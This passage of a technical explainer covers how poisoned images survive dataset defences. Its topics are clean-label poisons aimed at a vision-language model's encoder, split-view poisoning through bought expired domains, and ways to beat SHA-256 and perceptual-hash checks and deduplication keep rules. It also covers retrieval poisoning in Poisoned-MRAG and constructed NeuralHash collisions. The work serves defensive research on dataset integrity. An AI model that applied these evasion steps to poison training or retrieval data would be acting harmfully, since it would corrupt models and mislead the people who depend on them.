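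Suppose that a dataset contains 10,000 harmless re-saved copies of various photos and 10 poisoned copies. If the hash matches 99% of each kind to their originals, the matching images will include about 9,900 harmless copies and 10 poisoned ones. One copy in a thousand was poisoned before the check, and one matching copy in a thousand is poisoned after it. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{harmless})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{harmless})}.$$

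When harmless and poisoned copies both nearly always match the original, the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The exact distance is hardly more useful, because a harmless JPEG copy and a poisoned copy may each be 0 or 2 bits from the original.

The lack of a match is no more informative, because a poisoned image can only match an original that someone else has. Xu and colleagues collected 200 photos of low-fuel lights and 200 of check-engine lights and paired them at random, but the method doesn't require the photos to be public. An attacker could photograph the dashboard of a parked car, or generate a suitable picture with an image generator, then poison it and post only the poisoned version. A deduplication program would find no match for it, just as it finds none for millions of ordinary photos that appear only once on the web. Using a different photo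 for each poisoned image also keeps the poisoned images from matching one another.

### Split-view poisoning

The dataset's maintainers certainly had the clean original in one kind of attack, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. The maintainers saw the original at a web address and listed that address in the dataset, but an attacker can change the image there before a user downloads it.

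The attacker needs control of the address but no special timing, so buying an expired domain name is enough. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and found that older datasets had more expired ones. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, from 2021, and 6.48% in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

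To find out whether anyone would receive poisoned files, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They served no images, only the standard "not found" error.

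Split-view poisoning suits the warning-light attack well. Suppose the list contains a photo of a low-fuel light with a caption that mentions low fuel, and the domain hosting it has expired. The attacker cannot edit the caption but doesn't need to. They can buy the domain, poison a copy of the old photo, and serve it from the same address. The picture still fits the caption, and its pHash is probably the same as when the maintainers first saw it. The attack may be weaker than in Xu and colleagues' tests, though, because they rewrote their captions to stress the low-fuel light.

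### Checking for the exact file

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash with each entry. For the file $x_i$ that the maintainer saw at address $i$, the list would include $h_i=H(x_i)$, where $H$ is SHA-256. The user's program downloads a file $x_i'$ from that address and keeps it only if $H(x_i')=h_i$. The poisoned low-fuel photo would fail this check, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same SHA-256 hash.

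Exact hash matching also rejects images with harmless changes. In the team's test on Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million images were still online after five years, but only 1.1 million of them had kept their hash. A user who insisted on exact matches would have lost 62% of the available images and been left with a third of the original dataset. At a steady rate, the dataset would have shrunk by about 20% a year.

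Almost none of those losses would have prevented an attack. The team searched the same dataset for domains that had changed hands and now served visibly different images, and found one. Its owner was a domain speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. The team also compared LAION-400M at its release with their own download five months later, and found that 175 million images had changed by a strict measure based on CLIP features. They checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

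Cryptographic hashes raise far fewer false alarms where files are supposed to stay the same. Zahálka considered an attacker who breaks into a company's storage and replaces its training images with poisoned versions. When every training image was poisoned, one classifier's accuracy on ten-category images fell from 90% to 11%, about the same as random guessing. Zahálka recommends keeping a clean reference copy in several separate places and comparing SHA-256 or SHA-512 hashes before training. Nobody re-compresses pictures inside such an archive, so any mismatch deserves attention.

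For datasets distributed as web addresses, checking a perceptual hash instead of a cryptographic one would keep most of the re-saved images. Carlini and colleagues object that an attacker can fool a perceptual hash. If anything, this understates the problem, because a poison with a small perturbation budget will usually pass without any extra work. An attacker who wants to be certain can choose a perturbation that doesn't change the 64 combinations of pixel values that pHash uses.

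A perceptual check would still reject the speculator's advertisements. It would also reject a check-engine photo served in place of a low-fuel photo, unless the attacker had built a false match. The attacker would have to start from an image whose hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues list such looser checks as a subject for further research. But a perceptual check protects least against poisons that keep the original's appearance, which are also the ones a person is least likely to notice.

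### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets in their study added SHA-256 hashes of the images. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still had none. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs, includes a SHA-256 hash for each image and describes it as a safeguard against data poisoning. CommonPool needs the hashes because, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes, every user must download the images from the web again. LAION (2024), the organisation's announcement of a cleaned version of LAION-5B, recommends a check that uses MD5, an older cryptographic hash.

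| Dataset | Published image hash | Would the poisoned low-fuel photo pass a check against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256 | No |
| CommonPool | SHA-256 | No |
| Re-LAION-5B | MD5 | No, unless the attacker also made the original file |
| FaceScrub, PubFig | Cryptographic hash | No, but most download scripts skip the check |
| COYO-700M | pHash | Probably |
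| MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb, OBELISC | None when Carlini and colleagues checked | No check possible |

Known practical attacks on MD5 can produce two files with the same code only if the attacker constructs both. This is more limited than the attack Zahálka warns about, in which an attacker might easily pad a poisoned file until its MD5 code equals that of the original. Someone who buys an expired domain has to match a file someone else made, and MD5 still prevents that in practice. But someone who owned the address from the start could prepare a clean file and a poisoned file with the same code, show the clean one to the maintainers, and replace it with the poisoned one later. SHA-256 rules out both kinds of attack.

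A published hash protects users only if the download program checks the images against it. FaceScrub and PubFig, two face datasets, already had cryptographic hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their study. They examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

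Most people who download the larger datasets use a free tool called img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to verify hashes, but it is off by default. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, version 1.47.0 computes a SHA-256 hash of every file it downloads and stores it with the image, but compares it with the published hash only if the user specifies which column of the list holds the hashes and what type they are. The page recommends this check for users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. A user who follows the standard instructions therefore keeps the poisoned photo and stores its hash without checking it.

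BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI* summarises guidance that the US National Security Agency, CISA and several allied agencies published in 2025. The agencies recommend hash checks for web-scale datasets and regular fresh downloads by the maintainers. Fresh downloads would make the hashes more recent, so fewer harmless images would fail the check. They would also give an attacker who has already taken over an address another chance to have the poisoned file recorded as genuine.

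The main limit of exact checks is that a matching SHA-256 hash proves only that the user has the file the maintainer saw, not that the file was clean. If the attacker posts the poisoned low-fuel photo before the first crawl, the list will contain that photo's hash, and the check will reject any clean version put in its place.

For data with no trusted starting point, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. The count depends on how a program decides that two images are the same. SHA-256 treats harmless re-saved copies of a popular photo as different images, so they don't add to the photo's count. A perceptual hash matches those copies, but it also counts a poisoned copy on a single site as another appearance of the clean original, so the poisoned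 copy could be accepted because of the clean ones.

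## What deduplication does with a poisoned copy

If a web crawl collects both the clean low-fuel photo and its poisoned copy, each with its own caption, a deduplication program processes them in four steps. It searches for candidate pairs, decides which pairs match, merges matching pairs into groups, and applies a keep rule to choose what stays from each group. A match shows only that two photos are similar, so the first three steps can't identify which photo came first or which was altered. Once both photos are in the same group, the keep rule alone determines whether the model trains on the poisoned one.

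### From candidate pairs to groups

Filters remove many images before deduplication begins. Aubin and colleagues began MONET by discarding LAION and COYO images that were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or scored below 5 on an aesthetic predictor, a network that rates how attractive a picture looks. About 91 million of some 2.8 billion images passed, roughly 3%. Deduplication can remove a poisoned copy in favor of its clean original only if both pass these filters. A small or low-scoring original may be discarded, and an attacker can enlarge the poisoned copy enough to pass the size filter.

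The team added smaller sources and synthetic images and removed repeats within each source, which left 121.1 million images. Safety filters cut this to 118.6 million. The team then ran pHash across all sources, and SSCD with a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left 111.5 million. A match under either method was enough to remove an image. The low-fuel pair would probably match in one of the pHash rounds, and if it didn't, SSCD might still catch it.

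Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, counted two pictures as duplicates only if they fell in the same group under both pHash and SSCD. They cut 43.7 million candidate illustrations out of 394 million scanned pages from Harvard's library. They then grouped the pictures once by a longer, 144-bit version of pHash, allowing a Hamming distance of up to 16, and once by SSCD embedding, with a minimum similarity of 0.86.

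Their program compared only pictures whose hashes shared at least one of six 24-bit pieces. Hashes that differ in five bits or fewer always share a piece, but hashes that differ in 16 bits at random positions do so only about a quarter of the time, so the search misses many pairs that the threshold would accept. The program also skipped any piece shared by a very large number of pictures. A poisoned photo and its original should differ in only a few bits, so this shortcut would rarely stop the program from comparing them.

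Requiring both methods to agree before deleting an image protects distinct pictures, but it can also protect poisoned ones. To keep a poisoned photo in the dataset beside its original, an attacker has to defeat only one of the methods, for example by including SSCD in the search for the perturbation. With MONET's sequence, the attacker would have to defeat both. Scanned library books are an unlikely target because outsiders don't supply the pictures, but anyone could apply the same design to images from the web.

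The stricter requirement reduced deletions. Grouping by hash alone would have shrunk the 43.7 million pictures by 22.2%, and grouping by SSCD alone by 31.0%. Requiring both removed 19.6% of the 28.1 million pictures left after the team had dropped uncertain detections, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the other two. The final dataset has 22.6 million pictures.

A match does not have to lead to a deletion. For *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 24 million training samples for vision-language models from over 200 public datasets. They used SSCD with a threshold of 0.95, much stricter than MONET's. Their deduplication, which they call rigorous, worked on whole subsets rather than single images. A program flagged subsets that seemed to overlap, and people inspected them and merged some, such as three versions of the AI2D collection.

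The team also compared FineVision's 17.3 million images with the test images of 66 public benchmarks and found matches for about 1% of FineVision's images. When they trained a model without those images, its average score fell by 1.6 percentage points. They left the matching images in the released dataset because they did not regard a match as proof that a sample was contaminated. The program flagged near-duplicates but did not systematically remove them, so a poisoned low-fuel photo and its original could both be in the dataset.

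Wiedmann and colleagues also tried combining all the questions about one image into a single conversation, which did not improve the model. If the program merged a clean picture and its poisoned copy this way, it would keep one picture and both texts. Keeping the clean picture would remove the poison. If the program kept the poisoned picture instead, that picture would gain a second truthful text about low fuel, which would further train the model to connect check-engine features with petrol.

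All three teams used tools made for finding copies. Other pipelines group images by the features of a general-purpose network. NVIDIA's *Duplicate Identification*, a guide to software for preparing video datasets, gives an example of this kind that treats items as duplicates when their cosine similarity is 0.9 or more. If such a pipeline used the vision encoder the attacker had targeted, or a similar one, it might fail to match the poisoned photo to its clean original and match it to a photo of a check-engine light instead. It would then delete either the poisoned photo or a genuine check-engine photo.

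| Dataset | What counts as a match | What follows | Which copy stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONET | pHash, or SSCD at 0.75 or more | One copy per group stays | Highest resolution, then aesthetic score (SSCD round) |
| Institutional Books | The same group under both pHash (at most 16 of 144 bits) and SSCD (0.86 or more) | One copy per group stays | Highest detection confidence |
| FineVision | SSCD at 0.95 or more | People merge some overlapping subsets; images that match benchmarks stay | No rule for single images |

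### Which copy stays

A dataset builder must first choose whether to delete a whole group of near-duplicates or keep one image from it. Voxel51's *Image Deduplication Plugin*, an add-on for a program that displays image datasets, offers both options. Deleting the whole group removes the poisoned photo without anyone having to identify it.

Deleting whole groups of near-duplicates would discard many clean images, because nearly all groups consist of harmless copies. In Institutional Books, 94.4% of the groups held a single picture, and deleting all the remaining groups would have removed more than a million distinct pictures. The rule would also let anyone remove a clean image by planting a near-duplicate of it. Most dataset builders therefore keep one image per group, chosen for quality or convenience, since they are not looking for poison.

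MONET's SSCD round kept the copy with the highest resolution and used the aesthetic score to break ties. This rule is sensible for a dataset meant to train image generators, but an attacker can exploit it by enlarging a file. The attacker could create the poisoned photo at 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5, and then enlarge it to 1,344 by 1,344. The model's software shrinks the picture back to 336 by 336 before the vision encoder reads it, which should restore most of the perturbation. The enlarged file contains no more detail than the small one, but a rule that counts pixels would rank it above a clean 1,000 by 1,000 original.

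If the two files are the same size, the aesthetic score decides which one is kept. LAION's aesthetic predictor is a small network that rates a picture from its CLIP features, and LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder is also a CLIP model. Changing the poisoned photo's features to resemble those of a check-engine photo would therefore probably move its aesthetic score towards that photo's. An attacker could choose an attractive check-engine photo as the target, or add the aesthetic score to the search directly.

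Aubin and colleagues describe this keep rule only for the SSCD round. The low-fuel pair would probably match earlier, under pHash, where a different rule may have applied. Many programs keep the first copy they read, so the order of the files determines which copy survives. Ordering files by when each picture first appeared online would favour clean originals, because a poisoned copy has to be made from an existing photo. But a crawler records when it found a picture, which may be years after someone posted it.

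Mendez and colleagues used a detector to mark regions of the page as illustrations, and kept the picture with the highest detection confidence. In *VL-Dedup*, Liu and colleagues kept the record with the highest CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption fits its image. NVIDIA's example ranks copies by distance from the centre of a cluster, then by ID.

CLIPScore might be higher for the clean original in the warning-light example. The poisoned photo's caption describes a low-fuel light, while its features resemble those of a check-engine light, so the caption should fit it less well. But both are dashboard warning lights, so the drop in score may be small. The attacker's detailed caption may also score better than the short alt text that came with the original. Like the aesthetic score and the detection confidence, CLIPScore comes from a neural network, and an attacker with a copy of that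 network can try to raise the score.

Later filters can delete the copy that deduplication kept. MONET's pipeline removed 2.42 million images from stock-photo sites and other listed domains after deduplication, and another 3.36 million that probably had watermarks. If the clean original came from a stock-photo site and had the higher resolution, deduplication would delete the poisoned copy and the later filter would delete the original. If the filter had run first, deduplication would have kept the poisoned copy because the original would already have been gone.

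### Fifty poisoned photos

Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once the training set contained over 50 poisoned photos. We can roughly estimate how many of 50 would survive deduplication in different situations, but these numbers are calculated from assumptions, not measured.

Let $n$ be the number of poisoned photos, each made from a different original, and let $a$ be the share whose clean original is also in the dataset. Let $m$ be the probability that the program matches such a pair, and $k$ the probability that the keep rule then retains the poisoned photo. The expected number of poisoned photos left is

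$$n\,\bigl(1-a\,m\,(1-k)\bigr).$$

Suppose every original is present, every pair matches, and the program keeps one photo of each pair at random. Then $a=m=1$ and $k=1/2$, so about 25 poisoned photos remain. The number would vary by chance, usually between 18 and 32.

| Situation | Poisoned photos left | Clean originals left |
|---|---|---|
| All originals present; the program keeps one copy at random | about 25 | about 25 |
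| All originals present; the program deletes every matching image | 0 | 0 |
| All originals present; the larger file stays, and the attacker's files are larger | 50 | 0 |
| All originals present; the larger file stays, and the originals are larger | 0 | 50 |
| Ten originals present; 95% of pairs match; the program keeps one copy at random | about 45 | about 5 |
| No originals present | 50 | none to begin with |

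Halving the number of poisoned photos from 50 to 25 would weaken the attack but probably not stop it, since Xu and colleagues still succeeded more than 60% of the time with 30.

The table assumes one clean copy of each original, but a popular photo may have many. If the dataset contains nine clean copies of each original and the program keeps one image per group at random, each poisoned photo has a one in ten chance of being kept, so about five of the 50 remain. By posting each poisoned photo nine times, the attacker can raise the chance that a poisoned copy is kept back to one in two.

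An attacker has considerable control over all three probabilities in the formula. If the attacker uses unpublished photos, $a$ is zero, and neither the threshold nor the keep rule matters. A perturbation that changes the hash lowers $m$, and a larger file can raise $k$. The dataset builder can set $k$ to zero by deleting whole groups, but cannot influence $a$.

Deduplication can raise the proportion of poisoned images. A dataset of 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisoned ones, whose originals are not in the set, is 1.4% poisoned. If a third of the clean pairs are repeats, as Webster and colleagues estimated for LAION-2B, removing them leaves about 2,333 clean pairs and all 50 poisoned ones, which raises the poisoned share to 2.1%. This could strengthen the attack if the share of poisoned images matters more than their number, but which matters more is still unknown.

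### When one wrong link joins many groups

So far, each group has contained copies of a single picture. Real groups can mix different pictures because programs usually merge every chain of matches, and the two ends of a chain may look nothing alike. A group of $s$ images needs only $s-1$ matches to form, but the program then treats all $s(s-1)/2$ pairs as copies.

For example, a dashboard photo with both the low-fuel and check-engine lights lit might match one photo with only the low-fuel light lit and another with only the check-engine light lit. The three photos then form one group, and the keep rule deletes two of them. Poisoned copies of any of the three join the same group.

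Liu and colleagues measured this using 50,000 captioned photos of everyday scenes and products. They trained a standard classifier to recognise matching records from 11 measures of the images and captions, including pHash and SSCD similarity. On 9,494 labelled test pairs, the classifier made no false matches and missed three true ones. But merging all its matches into groups wrongly put 7,711,852 pairs of test records together, about 43% of all possible pairs. One group contained 33,362 of the 50,000 records.

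One of the chains in that group began with a photo of people playing frisbee. A second record had the same photo but a caption about a giraffe and a zebra. That caption differed by one word from the caption of a real giraffe photo, so the classifier linked the mislabelled frisbee record to the giraffe record. Only one cross-scene pair had a label, and it matched the mislabelled record with a different record of the giraffe photo. The classifier had correctly rejected that pair, so the labelled pairs did not reveal the error.

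The remedy was to cap group size. The program merges matches in order from most to least certain, skipping any merger that would create a group larger than the cap. With a cap of five, the number of wrongly joined pairs fell from 7,711,852 to 385. For the classifier that Liu and colleagues chose for their own system, it fell from 307 to 106. Deleting individual bad links would have worked less well, because only 147 of those 307 pairs could be separated by removing a single link. The others were connected by several chains.

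The 7.7 million figure comes from one classifier, and simpler methods did much better on the same photos. Grouping by SSCD similarity alone, without any cap, scored 0.9998 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both false joins and missed copies, while the classifier's groups scored 0.0023. The test was easy for SSCD, though, because the repeated scenes were identical files with different captions. When Liu and colleagues added photos that showed one product from several angles, SSCD failed to match most of them, but that would not matter to a dataset builder who wants to keep distinct photos.

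MONET's groups seem to have stayed small, since 64 neighbours per image covered the largest one its builders saw. In Institutional Books, the largest SSCD groups before filtering included one of 824,599 decorative elements and another of 418,436 barcodes. Barcodes that encode different numbers can look almost identical, and Mendez and colleagues do not say how much of the grouping came from pictures that look alike and how much from chains.

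If a poisoned photo lands in a very large group and the program keeps one image at random, the photo will almost certainly be deleted. In a group of 33,362, its chance of staying is 0.003%. But the program also deletes 33,360 other records, so chaining is a poor defence.

Capping group size makes a poisoned copy of a popular picture more likely to survive deduplication. Suppose 99 clean copies and one poisoned copy of a photo all match, and deduplication keeps one image at random from each group. Without a cap, they form one group, and the poisoned copy has a 1% chance of staying. A cap of five images splits them into at least 20 groups. If the groups are full, the poisoned copy's chance rises to 20%, and at least 19 clean copies stay as well.

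The right cap therefore depends on how often pictures repeat. When Liu and colleagues extended some groups to 10, 20 or 40 true copies, a cap of five lowered their score to 0.2994, while a cap of 64 gave 0.9981. On the web, where one picture can appear thousands of times, even a cap of 64 would leave many copies.

### Captions that go with the images

The keep rule can discard information even when the group is correct. Several people may have captioned the same photo, each mentioning different details, but a program that keeps one record keeps only one caption. In one of Liu and colleagues' groups, the deleted caption described a long-haired cat lying on a white bed. The retained caption mentioned the bed and a small television, but not the cat's hair or the bed's colour.

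To see how common this is, the team took 50 groups with 237 records and kept the record with the highest CLIPScore from each group. Two AI models then checked whether the 187 deleted captions contained correct information that no retained caption stated. Both models found such information in 70 of the deleted captions (37%), and at least one model found it in 141 (75%).

The team's own system uses a vision-language model to check whether two captions in a group complement each other, and keeps both records if they do. From the same 237 records, it kept 183, set aside 26 for a person to review and deleted 28. Between 5 and 15 of those deletions lost a fact. Most of the improvement came from deleting far fewer records, but the system's deletions were also less likely to lose a fact. A random 28 of the simple rule's 187 deletions would have included 10 to 21 that lost facts.

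Preserving captions makes a poisoned copy harder to remove. Xu and colleagues' captions are detailed and truthful. If the poisoned photo's caption describes the low-fuel symbol and the original's caption names the make of the car, a program that keeps records whose captions add information will keep both, including the poisoned image. A safer variant would attach all the captions to one image, but the program would still have to choose which image to keep.

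The simpler rule can keep the poisoned photo and remove the original. The dataset then loses a clean image and a correct caption, and the attacker's text becomes the only description of that scene. This loss is hard to spot with a clean-label poison, because the remaining picture and caption appear to match.

### Poisons that repeat one picture

Deduplication is most useful against an attacker who relies on many copies of the same image. Suppose the attacker has only one low-fuel photo and makes 50 poisoned versions of it, each aimed at a different check-engine photo. Every version stays within 8 levels of the original at each pixel, so no two versions differ by more than 16 levels at any pixel. A perceptual hash should match nearly all of them to one another. If they form one group, a program that keeps one image per group reduces the 50 poisoned photos to one, whether or not the clean original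 is in the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested no fewer than five poisoned photos, so a single one would be a much weaker attack than any they reported.

In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested duplicate removal against both repeated and distinct images, but in retrieval rather than training. The systems they attacked search a database for images and texts related to a user's question and pass them to a vision-language model, which uses them to write its answer. A poisoned entry can therefore mislead the model without changing it. The larger of their two databases, InfoSeek, held 481,782 image-text pairs.

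For each of 50 questions about a picture, the team inserted five malicious pairs meant to produce a false answer. In the first version, all five pairs used an exact copy of the picture in the question, each with a differently worded false text. In the second version, an image generator made a picture to fit each false text. The team then altered each generated picture by up to 32/255 per pixel value, four times the limit Xu and colleagues used, so that the search program would rate it as similar to the picture in the question.

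The defense compared the SHA-256 hashes of images in the database and removed repeated images. The table gives the share of questions to which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used for this test, gave the attacker's answer. OVEN, the second database, has 335,135 pairs.

| Attack | InfoSeek, before removal | InfoSeek, after removal | OVEN, before removal | OVEN, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image repeated five times | 98% | 54% | 96% | 78% |
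| Five separately generated and altered images | 94% | 94% | 88% | 88% |

Deduplication left one copy of the repeated image for each question, which reduced the malicious entries from all three of the search program's results to one. That entry still produced the attacker's answer about half the time in one database and more than three quarters of the time in the other. The separately generated images had different SHA-256 hashes, so the defence removed none of them.

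The result probably doesn't carry over directly to training. A single entry can determine an answer when it is in the model's input alongside the question, but in training each poisoned photo is mixed with thousands of other examples. Losing four copies out of five may therefore weaken a training attack more than it weakened this one.

SHA-256 is also the easiest version of this defence to get around, since changing one pixel in each copy is enough. A perceptual hash would still match the copies because it tolerates small changes. Liu, Yuan and colleagues did not test one. It would probably have done little against the second attack, because the generated pictures were separate images and would match only if their layouts were almost the same.

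In training, too, near-duplicate removal forces an attacker to find a different photo for each poisoned image. This is a real obstacle if the attack depends on one particular picture, such as a company's logo or a single portrait, but a small one for warning lights, because suitable photos are easy to find or take.

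## Constructed collisions and the NeuralHash case

A poisoned photo and its clean original match because they look alike. People can also make two dissimilar pictures match by altering one until its hash equals, or nearly equals, the other's. Much of what researchers know about these constructed collisions comes from work on systems that search for child-abuse images, especially NeuralHash, the 96-bit neural hash that Apple presented in 2021.

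### Why different pictures can share a hash

Different pictures must share hashes because a hash is much shorter than a picture. NeuralHash has $2^{96}$, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible hashes. The number of possible colour pictures at its input size, 360 by 360 pixels, has more than 900,000 digits. On average, then, a vast number of pictures share each hash, although nearly all of them would look like random noise.

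The same argument applies to SHA-256, but similar files get unrelated SHA-256 codes, so a failed attempt doesn't help an attacker choose what to try next. Perceptual hashes give similar pictures similar codes. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post from the week of the first collision, explains that a program can therefore change a picture in small steps, each bringing its hash closer to the target. The post leaves open whether anyone could design a perceptual hash without this weakness.

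Finding the right steps is easy when the hash function is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. Neural networks are differentiable because training them requires the same kind of calculation. Most of pHash is differentiable too. Each of its 64 coefficients is a weighted sum of pixel values, so raising a given pixel by one level always changes a given coefficient by the same amount. The exception is the last step, which turns the coefficients into bits, because most small changes leave a bit the same and a few flip it. Attack programs avoid this problem by working with the numbers used to compute the bits.

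An attacker who can't calculate these effects directly may still be able to approximate the hash function. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, found that NeuralHash behaves much like a weighted sum of pixel values, despite being a deep network. This let them produce near-collisions without access to the network's internal calculations.

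### What the search minimizes

Published attacks differ in detail, but most solve some version of this problem:

$$\min_{x'}\ D\bigl(H(x'),h_t\bigr)+c\,V(x',x).$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the altered version, $H$ is the hash function and $h_t$ is the hash the attacker wants to match. The term $D$ is the distance between the altered picture's hash and the target, while $V$ penalizes visible differences from the original. The number $c$ sets the balance between them. With a small $c$, the search will usually reach the target but may leave obvious marks, whereas a large $c$ will leave the picture looking almost untouched but may prevent a match.

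Xu and colleagues solved a similar problem to make the poisoned low-fuel photo, but they matched a vision encoder's features instead of a hash and used a fixed pixel limit instead of a penalty. In both cases the attacker needs only the target's features or hash, so someone who knows an image's hash can target it without having seen the image.

An exact collision takes much more change than evading an exact match, because every bit has to match, whereas evasion requires flipping only one. Two unrelated photos differ in about 31 of pHash's 64 bits, so the search must move about 31 coefficients across the median. A change within the 8/255 budget of the low-fuel poison can move one coefficient by about 207 units, or 31 coefficients by about $207/\sqrt{31}\approx 37$ units each. The coefficients of an ordinary photo are spread over hundreds of units, so many of them would be too far from the median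 to cross it. A pHash collision with an arbitrary photo will therefore usually need larger pixel changes than a typical poison.

The task is much easier if the attacker will accept a match with any picture. If pHash codes were random, the closest of 100 million codes would differ from a given photo's in only about 10 bits. The attacker would then have to move 10 coefficients and could move each by about 65 units. With a match threshold of 4 bits, only six coefficients would have to move. Real codes are not random, and many photos share a layout, so the closest code is often closer than this estimate.

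### Apple's plan

In early August 2021, Apple announced that its devices would check photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos for known child-abuse images. The device would compute each photo's NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes from child-safety organisations. The encryption would hide the result from both the device and Apple until an account had passed a set number of matches, initially 30. Apple's servers could then decrypt low-resolution versions of the matching photos. Employees would review these and report confirmed abuse material to a child-safety organisation, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

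*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) explains how Apple chose the threshold of 30 matches. Apple compared the list with 100 million photos that were not abuse material and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and it wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to stay below one in a trillion. The figures are plausible if false matches are independent. An account with five million photos would then have five false matches on average, and its chance of reaching 30 would be about three in 100 trillion.

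This calculation covers only accidental matches. Someone who can construct one collision can construct 30 and send them all to the same person. The same document describes a further check to guard against this. Before any employee saw the low-resolution versions, the server would compare them with the known abuse images using a different perceptual hash. Apple said it would choose this hash to reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash.

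### The first collisions and Apple's reply

On 18 August, AsuharietYgvar, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, published details of NeuralHash taken from Apple's own software. According to *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021), the model had already been in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system. Anyone could now run NeuralHash on an ordinary computer. Vice reported that within hours someone had produced two clearly different images with the same hash. Educated Guesswork names the person as Cory Cornelius.

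A day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a post by the co-founder of a computer-vision company, noted that the quality of the altered images had improved significantly. By 8 September, a website showed photos of kittens that all had the same NeuralHash as a photo of a dog. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a running collection of reactions to the news, links to the site and reproduces its explanation. The kittens show that an attacker can make several pictures match one particular hash, as someone trying to exceed the limit of 30 with a single known hash might want to do.

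The copied model's hash of an image could vary between devices because they round the network's calculations differently. AsuharietYgvar warned that the hashes could differ by a few bits, and one developer reported a difference of 9 bits between an iPad and a Mac. Apple's system looked for exact matches, so a collision that worked on one device might have failed on another. But the same rounding differences could also have made the system miss genuine copies, so Apple would have had to fix the problem.

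Apple told Vice that the published model was a generic version, not the final one, and that the algorithm was never meant to be secret, since researchers were supposed to be able to inspect it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that if collisions existed for this version, he would expect them in the final one too. Apple's main defence was the hash on its servers, whose details were not public. It told reporters on a call that this hash would identify a constructed collision as an error before the image reached a human reviewer.

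Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doubted that the server-side hash had been part of the original design, because Apple's first specification did not mention it. Apple may have added it after the initial announcement, but it did not invent it in response to the collision. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) covered the document that describes it on 13 August, five days before AsuharietYgvar published the model. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

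The defence depends on the server-side hash being both independent of NeuralHash and secret. Independence means that pictures which collide under one hash are unlikely to collide under the other. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a server that fails this requirement because it computes a SHA-1 code, an older cryptographic hash, from the NeuralHash itself. The SHA-1 codes would look nothing like the NeuralHashes, but any two pictures with the same NeuralHash would also have the same SHA-1 code. Another Educated Guesswork post argues that the server-side hash must be secret because an attacker who knew both functions might be able to build a picture that matched under both.

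A little evidence suggests that a different network can tell colliding pictures apart. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* reports that Roboflow's co-founder, Brad Dwyer, tried the first colliding pair on CLIP, which distinguished the two images. But this was only one pair, and nobody had built it to fool CLIP. Dwyer wrote that it was unclear how hard it would be to make a single image that fooled both NeuralHash and Apple's server-side hash. Nobody outside Apple could test this, because Apple kept the server-side hash secret and never launched the system.

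Human review was the last safeguard. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Vice that constructed collisions could only annoy Apple's reviewers until the company learned to filter them out. An attacker would also have needed to know hashes on the encrypted list, create more than 30 colliding pictures, and get them into the victim's photo library. Encryption made the hashes harder to learn, but anyone who already had a listed image could compute its hash. The collisions showed that NeuralHash could not be trusted on its own, but not that Apple's full system would have reported an innocent person.

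### The withdrawal

Fortune (2021) reported on 3 September that Apple was delaying the launch. Much of the opposition had little to do with collisions. Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that governments or others could extend the technology to other kinds of content. In December 2022, Apple said that it would not go ahead, arguing that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data" (quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*). According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), Apple explained its decision more fully the following year, in response to a child-safety group.

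NeuralHash remained on Apple devices after the plan ended. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wrote that it was still on all of them, for a purpose Apple had not disclosed. They took their copy from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and studied collisions between unaltered photos. When they reported their findings to Apple, the company reproduced all of them and said it was investigating solutions.

### How often constructed collisions succeed

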